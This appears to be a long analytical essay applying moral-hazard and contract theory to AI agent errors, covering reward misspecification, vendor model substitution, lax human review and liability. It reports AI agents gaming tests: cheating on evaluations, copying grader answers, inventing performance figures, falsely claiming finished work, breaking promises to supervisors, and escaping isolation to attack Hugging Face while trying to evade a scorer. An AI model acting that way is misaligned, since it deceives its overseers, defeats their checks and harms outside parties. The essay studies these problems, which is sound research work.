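It would help to know whether the AI agent could have caught the error. If a fresh session of the database agent, asked only whether the routine creates the tables, immediately noticed that the routine discards any command beginning with a comment, then the agent had the necessary skill. That alone would not show that it preferred to look finished, since even good spellers can overlook misprints until told to look. A better comparison would give two groups of sessions the same task and the same reminder to check, but tell only one group that an incomplete result is acceptable. An agent that cannot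 see the gap should miss it equally often in both groups. If the sessions allowed to leave gaps reported more of them, the other sessions had probably noticed gaps without reporting them.

Even if such a preference turned out to be common, pay still wouldn't help, because a habit of sounding finished involves no burden that a bonus could offset. Kolt's case against incentive design would still hold, but his diagnosis would be wrong, and the choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis. Developers can reduce incompetence by making models more capable, but a more capable model that prefers to look finished might only get better at making unfinished work look complete. Users would complain less in either case, so the developer couldn't tell from a drop in complaints whether the work had improved or only the reports.

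## The view that training builds the errors in

An AI agent that prefers to appear to have finished its task most likely got that preference from training. If a developer rewards something close to, but not exactly, what it wants, the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The model then repeats that behaviour for users who had no part in setting the reward. If training is a contract, it ended before the user's task began, so the deployed model can no longer earn rewards under it.

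In a loose sense, training causes everything a model does. A coding agent that fails because it has never encountered a certain kind of database also fails because of its training. To differ from an explanation based on honest incompetence, this view has to claim more narrowly that training rewarded the error itself or something that came along with it.

### The reward as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function (the rule that scores the system's behavior) with a contract between people. They start from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the things that matter. Even an order for 100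 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook some circumstances, lack the time to deal with others, and do not always know how to turn what they care about into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect flawed rewards to be routine. They cite a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle a group of targets to collect points and never finished the race.

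In the boat race, the designers could see every move, and watching more closely would not have helped until somebody changed how points were awarded. Holmström's machine owner has a different problem, because she knows what she wants to pay for but cannot see it. With language models, the two problems can overlap. An automatic grader scores much of their training and checks only what its designers specified, so a person may never look at the action that earned the reward.

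Human agents often respect terms that their contracts leave out. A worker paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase in her path, because breaking it could get her sued, harm her reputation or make her feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The example fits language models less well, since they have learned from human writing that people care about vases. But a model can know about an unstated term without acting on it, and rewarding it only for moving boxes will reinforce vase-breaking whenever that saves time.

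Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that their comparison fails because employees have their own interests, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so there would seem to be no conflict for incentives to overcome. They answer that the system's goal comes from the stated reward function, so the system and the designer are in conflict wherever that function differs from what the designer wanted. They call a system weakly strategic if it pursues its own reward in ways that leave people worse off, and strongly strategic if it would also manipulate people or alter itself to protect its reward function.

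The moral hazard model assumes that the system pursues reward, which a language model may not do. A worker responds to a bonus because he expects to receive it, whereas a training reward strengthens behaviour the model has already produced, whether or not the model expected a reward.

Even a deployed model might still have something to gain, since developers may train a later version on records of its sessions and the model might care how that version turns out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a related possibility, that a robot expecting its designer to rewrite the reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

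### Paying for half of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard treatment of what happens when an employer can measure only part of the work. Suppose a programmer puts effort *x* into making a program pass its tests and effort *y* into cases the tests do not cover. The client values both equally, so the work is worth *x* + *y* to her. The effort costs him (*x*² + *y*²)/2, so each extra unit of either is more tiresome than the last. If she could see both, she would want each at 1, the point at which a little more effort would add as much cost as value. The work would then be worth 2 and cost him 1, leaving a surplus of 1 to share.

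But she sees only the tests, so she pays him a bonus *b* for each unit of *x*. He chooses *x* to make *bx* − *x*²/2 as large as possible, which gives *x* = *b*. He leaves *y* at zero, because it tires him and earns nothing. The surplus is

*b* − *b*²/2,

which is largest at *b* = 1, where it equals 0.5. A larger bonus makes matters worse. At *b* = 2 he works so hard on the tests that the cost of his effort uses up the whole surplus. The best bonus therefore yields half of what the two could have had, even though the programmer puts as much effort into the tests as the client would want if she could see everything.

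Specification gaming adds a third activity. Suppose he can also spend effort *z* on code that recognises the tests and passes them without solving anything. A unit of *z* raises the measured score as much as a unit of *x* and costs him the same, but it is worth nothing to the client. He now does *b* units each of *x* and *z*, and the surplus falls to *b* − *b*². The best bonus is 1/2, which yields a surplus of only 0.25.

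| What the client pays for | Passing tests honestly | Uncovered cases | Gaming the tests | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both useful activities, 1 per unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test results, bonus 1, no way to game them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Test results, bonus 1, gaming possible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test results, bonus 1/2, gaming possible | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

When the measure is poor, the client does better with a weaker incentive. Baker's 1992 work on imperfect performance measures belongs to the same line of theory, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on Baker and on Holmstrom and Milgrom to analyse AI training.

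In these examples, work on one activity does not make the other more tiring. But when two activities compete for the same hours, a bonus for one draws effort away from the other, and it may be best to offer no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist. Their example is a teacher who would drill pupils for the test and spend less time on creative problem-solving if her pay depended on their scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the point to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but cooperation with other drivers is hard to score, so they may have to reward speed less than they could.

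A developer has one advantage over the client, because she chose the measure and can read exactly what it counts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* identifies this transparency as what distinguishes AI from other uses of the theory. She also faces a problem that the client does not, because the programmer stops at *x* = *b* when the work tires him, as a training algorithm never would.

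### A stronger optimiser

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent without this brake, which raises its score as far as limited resources allow. In their example, a website recommends posts, and its value to its designers is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The score counts only revenue and engagement.

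Say the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a value of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, which the score counts, the value rises at first. It reaches 20 when all four stand at 5, so a designer who checked then would see a real improvement. But the score can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are at zero. By then the score has risen from 2 to 14.1, while the value has fallen to 14.1, below its starting level.

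Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest possible level. They also give the conditions for the loss to have no limit, which are roughly that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere cannot make up for endless losses. In the multitask model, the programmer's neglect of uncovered cases still leaves a surplus of 0.5 and a more capable programmer would be welcome, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a more capable optimiser can leave people worse off.

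Actual training stops well short of this limit. Developers also revise their rewards as they go, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can keep the value rising. But there are signs of the same drift. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, the gap between the measured score and real performance widened as the agents had more steps to work with.

### Models that work on the score

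Two investigations of OpenAI models in 2026 show how far gaming can go. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had vouched for a file it never ran. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using forbidden strategies, to improve the result. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

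The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was that wide because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also says the wording of the prompts and tasks may influence how much a model cheats, so the instructions may be partly at fault.

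The second case went much further. ExploitGym is a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

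Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records and found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof string for any task. But the agents' written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They spent the following days looking for a way around that check, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding records that showed how the scorer worked. Understanding the scorer seemed to be a stronger motive than stealing answers.

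Some agents even wrecked their own runs to gain information for the others, which would make no sense for a worker paid only for his own results. Many of them already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training, which included some cooperative tasks, might have taught the agents to take on one another's requests. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how training produced the behaviour, so their report covers the motive in much more detail than its origin. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records.

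### What training adds

Comparing models with different training gives better evidence about where the errors come from. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three small Qwen models through fine-tuning on machine-generated examples and then reinforcement learning (training by reward) in an environment that allowed gaming. When then given programming problems from outside that environment, all three gamed them more often than before. For one model, the rate rose from 3% to 38%. The gaming had spread beyond the tasks on which training rewarded it, as the view predicts. On harder problems the pattern was similar but the rates were lower.

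Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two larger models that DeepSeek had built from the same base. The one trained mainly on example answers gamed 0.6% of its tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning gamed 13.9%. The comparison does not isolate reward as the cause, because the models differed in all their later training, but it rules out the base model as an explanation for the difference.

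Thaman also tested the models with the shortcuts removed. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a large log. The honest route took about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 finished in two by copying precomputed answers from a file meant for the grader. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the work honestly. Closing such loopholes across the benchmark cut gaming by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models succeeded as often as before. Since the models could do the work, incompetence cannot explain these cases.

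In about 72% of the gaming episodes, the model openly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning. One model invented performance figures for a program it had not built and explained, as many employees have, that it was prioritising a valid submission because time was short.

The rates vary too much to yield a general figure, because they depend heavily on the task and on the definition of gaming. Thaman tested 13 models, and none gamed more than 13.9% of its tasks. In *SpecBench*, one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, gamed 84% of a set of tasks that involved optimising kernels (low-level routines). GPT-5.1-Codex gamed fewer, 70.5%, but its measured scores overstated its real performance by more. A low rate therefore does not mean that the gaming does little damage.

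Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether the habit persists when it cannot help. Gui gave nine models 20 real programming problems and removed every trace of the published solutions from the environment. All but one still searched for the solution, mostly on the harder problems. Gui infers that they learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, but did not observe the training of any of these models. Because Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke gaming, the results don't show how common the habit is in ordinary work. Outside a test, a user who wants a bug fixed would often be glad if the agent found the official fix.

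The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which did nothing that Gui counted as gaming. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a document by Anthropic, the model's developer, reporting that early training versions of it had speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers accordingly. Later training may have removed the tendency or only its visible signs.

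### Dispositions that testing does not show

In the cases so far, the reward was at fault and the model did what the reward favoured. But a model can also learn the wrong thing from a good reward. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, a system that heads for the coin and one that runs right behave identically and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

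A tendency of this kind is hidden, so economists would treat it as a problem of adverse selection. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a company's choice of model this way, since the model's characteristics are hidden from the buyer. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI system as either an aligned type, whose goal is to help the designer, or a misaligned type, whose goal is to do harm but which has to keep its reports plausible to avoid detection.

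A test helps a buyer only if bad models are less likely to pass it than good ones. Suppose 1,000 models are on offer, and 100 of them tend to claim success where nobody is likely to check. Suppose also that the good models always pass the buyer's test. If the bad ones always pass too, 10% of the models that pass are bad, and the buyer has learned nothing. If the bad ones pass half the time, 900 good models and 50 bad ones get through, and the bad share falls to 50/950, or about 5%. A second test with the same pass rates among the remaining models would reduce it to 25/925, or about 3%.

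The second test achieves this only if its result is independent of the first result. Suppose instead that the test triggers the bad habit in half of the bad models and never in the others. The 50 bad models that passed would pass again however often the buyer repeated the test.

A test can also make the buyer's position worse. Suppose it rewards confident reports, so that bad models always pass, while good ones, which sometimes admit that they have failed, pass only 90% of the time. Out of 900 good models and 100 bad ones, 810 good and all 100 bad get through, and the share of bad ones rises from 10% to 11%. A clean result is reassuring only if bad models are less likely than good ones to produce it. METR raises a similar worry about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become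 more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

The analogy with hiring fails once the company has chosen a model. An employer who hires 100 people from a pool that is 5% bad gets about five bad workers. A company that picks one model from a similar pool and runs 100 sessions of it gets 100 copies of the same type, so there is about a 5% chance that all of them are bad and a 95% chance that none are.

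Rauba and colleagues illustrate adverse selection with a used car whose seller conceals its condition from the buyer. Unlike that seller, a developer may not know what its model will do in unfamiliar circumstances, and the model may lack this information too. A model can therefore have a hidden type without any deception.

Both explanations can also apply to the same model. Thaman cites research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to game its coding tasks in training also showed deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some later tests. A flawed measure had apparently created a disposition that extended well beyond the tasks it measured.

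### Why neither is shirking

Some gaming looks like shirking, as when o3 copied the answers in two steps instead of working through eight. The shirking explanation is that it chose this route because it was shorter, while the training explanation is that similar moves had earned rewards. If a shortcut took longer than the honest route, a shirker should stop using it, but a trained habit should persist.

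The evidence favours habit, at least on hard tasks. The models in Gui's study usually began with an honest attempt and turned to searching only when it stalled. The search added work without producing a solution, and in one case the model then solved the problem by analysing the code. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could have reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, but some ran for days. The idle worker in the bonus example saves himself an effort of 10, whereas these agents do not seem to have saved any effort.

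One possible reply is that if an agent behaves as if a passing score were very valuable, it will work hard to get one, and a long search may be its best remaining chance. That would be the kind of distortion Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which the agent works hard at the wrong thing. Economists count this as moral hazard too, because it comes from the agent's response to pay. But the reply only fits an agent that is still pursuing the score. If the model merely repeats what worked in training, changing the reward it could get now would make no difference.

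Hidden dispositions can also cause errors without any private cost. The system that runs to the right does not miss the coin to save effort. A bonus would not change how a model with a fixed disposition works, just as it did not change the two job candidates in the first section. It would not attract the better model either, because models do not apply for the job.

### Models that pursue the reward itself

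The distinction between habit and incentive no longer holds if training produces a model that tries to get reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, and define it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They point out that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing its grader, in which case it is not a reward-seeker.

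To measure reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They changed the model's beliefs through training because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test.

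They applied this to saved versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they stated that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to game its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

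None of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released, and the effect was uneven across tasks. Still, the late version meets a condition that the boat and the coin-runner do not, because it chooses differently when it expects different terms. The training view was supposed to explain errors without this part of moral hazard. The private cost is still missing, since breaking the promise saved the model no work and allowed it to finish the task.

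How such a model behaves after training depends on why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, for which approval is an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which seek approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to please graders that can no longer affect it. It has a hidden type, but its conduct also depends on the incentives it faces. *Friend or Foe* describes a 2024 proposal that relies on both facts. The principal mixes tests with real tasks without telling the AI system which is which, so that some misaligned systems eventually misbehave, while others behave well to avoid detection.

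A terminal reward-seeker could keep working for a reward that no longer exists. If it mistakes a user's task for another graded exercise, it will aim at whatever it thinks the grader wants, even though the contract ended with training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident may have done something similar. They spent days trying to evade a check on how they had obtained the proof string, but the scorer did not check this.

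## The view that the moral hazard lies with companies and overseers

The moral hazard model applies in its ordinary form to the companies that provide AI agents and the people who check the agents' work. OpenAI and the vendors that sell access to agents have revenue at stake, and overseers have salaries, careers and limited patience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no income to protect, whatever drove them, but there is no need to find an AI agent's equivalent of wages or tiredness when the model is applied to companies and overseers. On this view, AI agents make more errors than they need to because a company saved money in ways its customers could not see, or because an overseer approved work without reading it.

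### A vendor's hidden choice

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson model a vendor that takes on a buyer's task and secretly decides which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. The buyer sees only the quality of the result, and the vendor receives a share *α* of its value. Quality rises with the number of tokens *x*, quickly at first and then more slowly:

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

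Here *M* is the model's quality ceiling and *k* is its saturation rate, or how fast extra tokens bring quality towards the ceiling. Each token costs the vendor *c*, in the same units as quality. The vendor picks *x* to maximize *αq* − *cx*.

The first token adds *αMk* to the vendor's income, and every later token adds less. If the first token does not earn back its cost, none will, so the vendor does no work unless its share exceeds an activation threshold,

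*τ* = *c* ÷ (*Mk*).

Above the threshold, it adds tokens until the last one earns what it costs. The budget is then *x* = (1/*k*) ln(*α*/*τ*) and the quality is *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*). A larger share *α* gets the buyer better work but leaves her less of its value, and she does best at *α* = √*τ*.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04. The buyer then does best by giving the vendor a 0.2 share, and the vendor raises quality to 1 − 0.04/0.2, or 80% of the ceiling. The buyer keeps 80% of that, which is 64% of the ceiling. If she could run the model herself at the same cost per token, she would use twice as many tokens and reach 96% of the ceiling.

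| Vendor's share | Tokens, compared with a buyer running the model herself | Quality (% of ceiling) | Buyer keeps (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 60 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 72% | 90 | 54 |
| Buyer runs the model herself | 100% | 96 | 83, after paying for tokens |

The square-root rule is harder to apply when the vendor can choose between models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects. On MATH, a Llama model with 1 billion weights had a ceiling of 50% correct, and one with 3 billion had a ceiling of 82%. They set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. The rule gives a share of about 0.23 for the larger model, but at that share the vendor makes more profit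 by secretly using the smaller one. The vendor switches to the larger model only at a share of about 0.37. The buyer still benefits from offering that much, because she gets answers that are right about 70% of the time and keeps the equivalent of 45 percentage points. She would keep 37 points if she offered 0.14, the best share for the smaller model.

In another pairing, no share would persuade the vendor to switch to the more expensive model. That model had a ceiling of 75%, compared with 50% for the cheaper one, but it used almost 1,000 tokens before it produced any answers.

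Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm play the vendor. On MATH, it typically switched models at a share within 10–15% of the one predicted, and a second algorithm, playing the buyer, settled close to the predicted contract. These results confirm what a profit-seeking vendor would do under the paper's assumptions, but they are not evidence about real companies. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the larger models' costs so that a switching point would exist, and they assume that the buyer can judge quality at no cost.

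### Paying for results

Most vendors charge by the token, whatever the result. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The vendor could send some notes to a cheaper model, and the customer would attribute any poor summaries to the randomness of language models.

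Saig and colleagues propose that an automatic evaluator score each answer and that the price depend on the score. If answers only pass or fail, the smallest payment for a pass that gets the vendor to use the better model follows the formula for the smallest bonus, with the better model's extra cost in place of the cost of effort. Suppose the better model costs 10 more. If it passes 60% of easy tasks and the cheaper model passes 50%, the payment has to be 100. If the better model passes 40% of hard tasks and the cheaper one passes 20%, a payment of 50 is enough. Easy tasks can therefore require a larger payment, because their results are weaker evidence of which model the vendor used. Saig and colleagues found this in real data, where the contract for a set of entry-level programming problems was more expensive than the contract for a harder set.

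The buyer also doesn't know the vendor's costs. A contract that works for any cost up to a known limit raised the expected payment by about 15% in tests. For conversation, where the evaluator gave marks from 1 to 10, one of the best contracts paid nothing for the lowest mark, a basic rate for the middle marks and extra for the highest.

A vendor paid by score has the same opportunity as the programmer paid by test results, since it could tune its models to suit the evaluator. Checking answers also costs money, and a follow-up paper, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), studies when a buyer should pay for it.

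### Evidence that vendors cheat

Customers have few ways to find out which model they got. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that they usually see only the text that comes back. A vendor that substitutes a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests is even harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that no single response would reveal this, and that honest vendors also run the same model differently, so an unusual batch of answers may come from an honest vendor.

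The best evidence of substitution comes from a marginal part of the market, "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 of these services, which academics had used in 187 papers. The researchers compared answers from 24 connections, spread across three of the services, with the characteristic patterns of the advertised models, and 11 failed the test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers.

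Such a comparison can support a charge of substitution but cannot prove it, let alone intent. Unstable equipment might explain some of the difference in accuracy. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services, so they have little reputation to lose. The finding therefore fits the moral hazard model, but it does not easily apply to a large company whose customers know where to complain.

Evidence of overbilling is weaker. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, show that charging by the token rewards a vendor for reporting more tokens than the model produced, and they offer a method for an outside auditor to detect overreporting. A vendor could also make the model write longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways of doing this, and all of them lengthened answers substantially with little loss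 of usefulness. The researchers built these schemes themselves. They showed that vendors have an opportunity and a motive to lengthen answers, but they did not catch a vendor doing so.

### Overseers with little to find

Moral hazard can also affect the employee who checks an AI agent's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that a company must pay more for vigilance as AI errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains the reasoning and extends it.

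Suppose checking an item costs the overseer effort worth 1 and always catches an error if there is one. The AI errs with probability *p*, and the company pays the overseer *R* for each item that turns out correct. If she checks, she gets *R* − 1. If she approves the item unread, it is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so she expects (1 − *p*)*R*. She checks only if

*pR* ≥ 1, that is, if *R* ≥ 1/*p*.

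Now suppose each error that gets through costs the company 500.

| How often the AI errs | Smallest payment that makes her check | Average loss that checking prevents, per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

When the AI errs once in 100 items, the company would pay 1 to prevent an average loss of 5, but only if it could see the reviewer checking. Since it cannot, it would have to pay 100 to get her to check, and most of that would reward her for the AI's good work. The company does better to skip review and accept the errors. Wharton adds that a company might delay adopting better AI or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people attentive.

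The result holds if the overseer cares only about pay and effort, the company cannot watch her, and her pay depends only on whether the items are correct and cannot fall below zero. If she could lose money, the company could give her the same incentive at an average cost of 1 by paying her 1 for each correct item and fining her 99 for each wrong one, though few employees would accept those terms.

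Yin and colleagues prove that with more elaborate pay based on accuracy, such as team averages or random spot checks, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, although the growth their general proof guarantees is slower than 1/*p*. Their solution is to plant errors. If the company puts a known mistake into 5% of items and pays 20 for each one the overseer corrects, checking earns her 0.05 × 20 = 1 per item on average, however reliable the AI is. She must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones.

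Predictable errors help too, as Wharton notes. If the AI errs on one item in 100, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the items, its error rate there is one in ten. The company can therefore pay 10 for each correct item in that tenth and nothing for the rest, which averages 1 per item instead of 100.

### Evidence of lax review

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment that bears directly on the paradox. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of job applicants. By Mollick's account, recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

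Poor oversight does not always come from carelessness, however. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% under the influence of an AI suggestion. Those readers may have worked hard but trusted the AI too much, which would make them honestly incompetent overseers. The paper also models how people lose skill. They learn from dealing with AI failures, so when failures become rare, they have to do a larger share of the work unaided to stay competent. In the model, that share is more than nine in ten cases for radiology.

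Approving an AI's work without reading it can be sensible. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting AI decide alone gave better results than combining AI with people.

The field evidence comes mostly from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that someone else normally reviews before they are merged. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Only about 13,000 had any recorded review, and AI agents were the sole reviewers in 58.77% of those. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

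*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public projects over time. In mid-2025, people had reviewed fewer than half of the AI agents' merged pull requests. By early 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen close to the 14% that is usual for human work. Coding agents improved over those months, so the paradox alone would predict that the unreviewed share would rise. But the paper also cites a study that found individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time, as the paradox predicts. Both findings could be true if more people began reviewing while each became less thorough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another study, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

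Who reviews an AI agent's work may matter more than how many reviews it gets. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had set the AI agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of its pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones. That developer usually wants the change merged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends that nobody who benefits from approving an AI agent's output should oversee it. But an independent reviewer could be just as lazy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that very small differences in workers' ability to verify AI output can make them behave very differently, so rules that work for one overseer may fail with another.

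### Who pays when an AI agent errs

A company has more reason to take care if it has to pay for the harm its AI agents do. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain how US law could make it pay. If an AI agent counts as a product, a person harmed by a defect can claim against any company in the supply chain, usually without showing that the company was careless (strict liability). If the agent counts as a service, the provider is normally liable only if it failed to use reasonable care. A business that uses the agent may also be liable for choosing or supervising it carelessly, or simply because the agent was acting on its behalf. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian suggest that the rules for services may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous.

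Suppose an AI agent that issues refunds makes a harmful error in 10% of jobs, and each error costs someone 100. Extra testing would cost the developer 4 per job and halve the error rate, reducing the expected loss by 5 per job. A developer that bears the whole loss will pay for the testing. If its contract shifts half of the loss to the business that uses the agent, the developer saves only 2.5 and skips the testing. Under a rule of reasonable care, the developer is liable only if a court learns that it skipped the testing and finds that unreasonable. Strict liability has an advantage here because it does not depend on anyone discovering the skipped testing.

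If the developer always pays for an agent's errors, the business using the agent has no financial reason to check its refunds before they go out. One established answer is to place the loss on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian report that this is often the developer, since users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect. Developers can reply that they cannot estimate the risk because they do not know how customers will use their agents. Developers and customers could divide the loss by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable without one. Gabison and Xian wrote before companies had deployed such agents widely and drew partly on hypothetical cases, so the effect of liability on developers' care is so far a prediction.

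### Errors that better incentives would leave

Better contracts cannot remove errors that the best available model would make anyway. The most accurate model in Sreenivas and Larson's MMLU-Pro tests had a ceiling of 68%, so it would get about a third of its answers wrong however many tokens it used. If the ceiling is 80% in the example with a threshold of 0.04, 36 answers in 100 are wrong under the buyer's best contract. Of these, 20 would be wrong however many tokens the vendor used, and about 3 more would not be worth correcting even for a buyer who ran the model herself. The remaining 13 or so are wrong because the vendor used fewer tokens than the buyer would have.

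Incentives are also better at explaining how much care people take than what goes wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no customer to shortchange, but an outsider suffered part of the harm. A company that does not bear all the harm from an escape may spend too little on preventing one. This might help explain how the agents got out, but it does not explain why they went looking for records of how the scorer worked.

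The same is true of the coding agent that reported working database tables. A vendor's wish to save tokens could explain why the agent did not start the server and check. It does not explain the false report, because admitting that it had not checked would have taken about as many tokens. A company that profits from confident reports might not correct a training reward that favours them, but the false claim would still come from what the model had learned.

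## Whether AI agents respond to pay, threats and private costs

If moral hazard explains an AI agent's errors, the errors should change when the agent's own gains and losses change. Errors that come from misreading code or from a fixed habit learned in training will persist whatever the incentives. Researchers have offered language models payoffs, tips and bonuses, and have threatened them with replacement, but nearly all of these stakes existed only as words in a prompt. A model that changed its behaviour may therefore have been responding to the incentive itself, or it may have treated the words as an instruction.

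### A game with a price on helping

Malenfant based the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game on Holmström's 1982 account of teams, in which each member bears the whole cost of his effort but receives only part of what it earns for the group. In the main version, two AI agents each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Suppose one agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the 13 is unsafe. The agent will probably take the 13 unless the other agent warns it, in which case it can take the 8, the best safe option.

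Each agent begins by choosing what to work on. It can answer an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pay 0.10 for a query that reveals the other agent's unsafe option. An agent that queries can then post an anonymous warning. Afterwards each agent picks from its own list, earning 0.15 if it picks the best safe option and another 0.50 if both agents do. If both pass on what they learn and heed the warnings they get, an agent's payoffs are:

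| | Other agent queries | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

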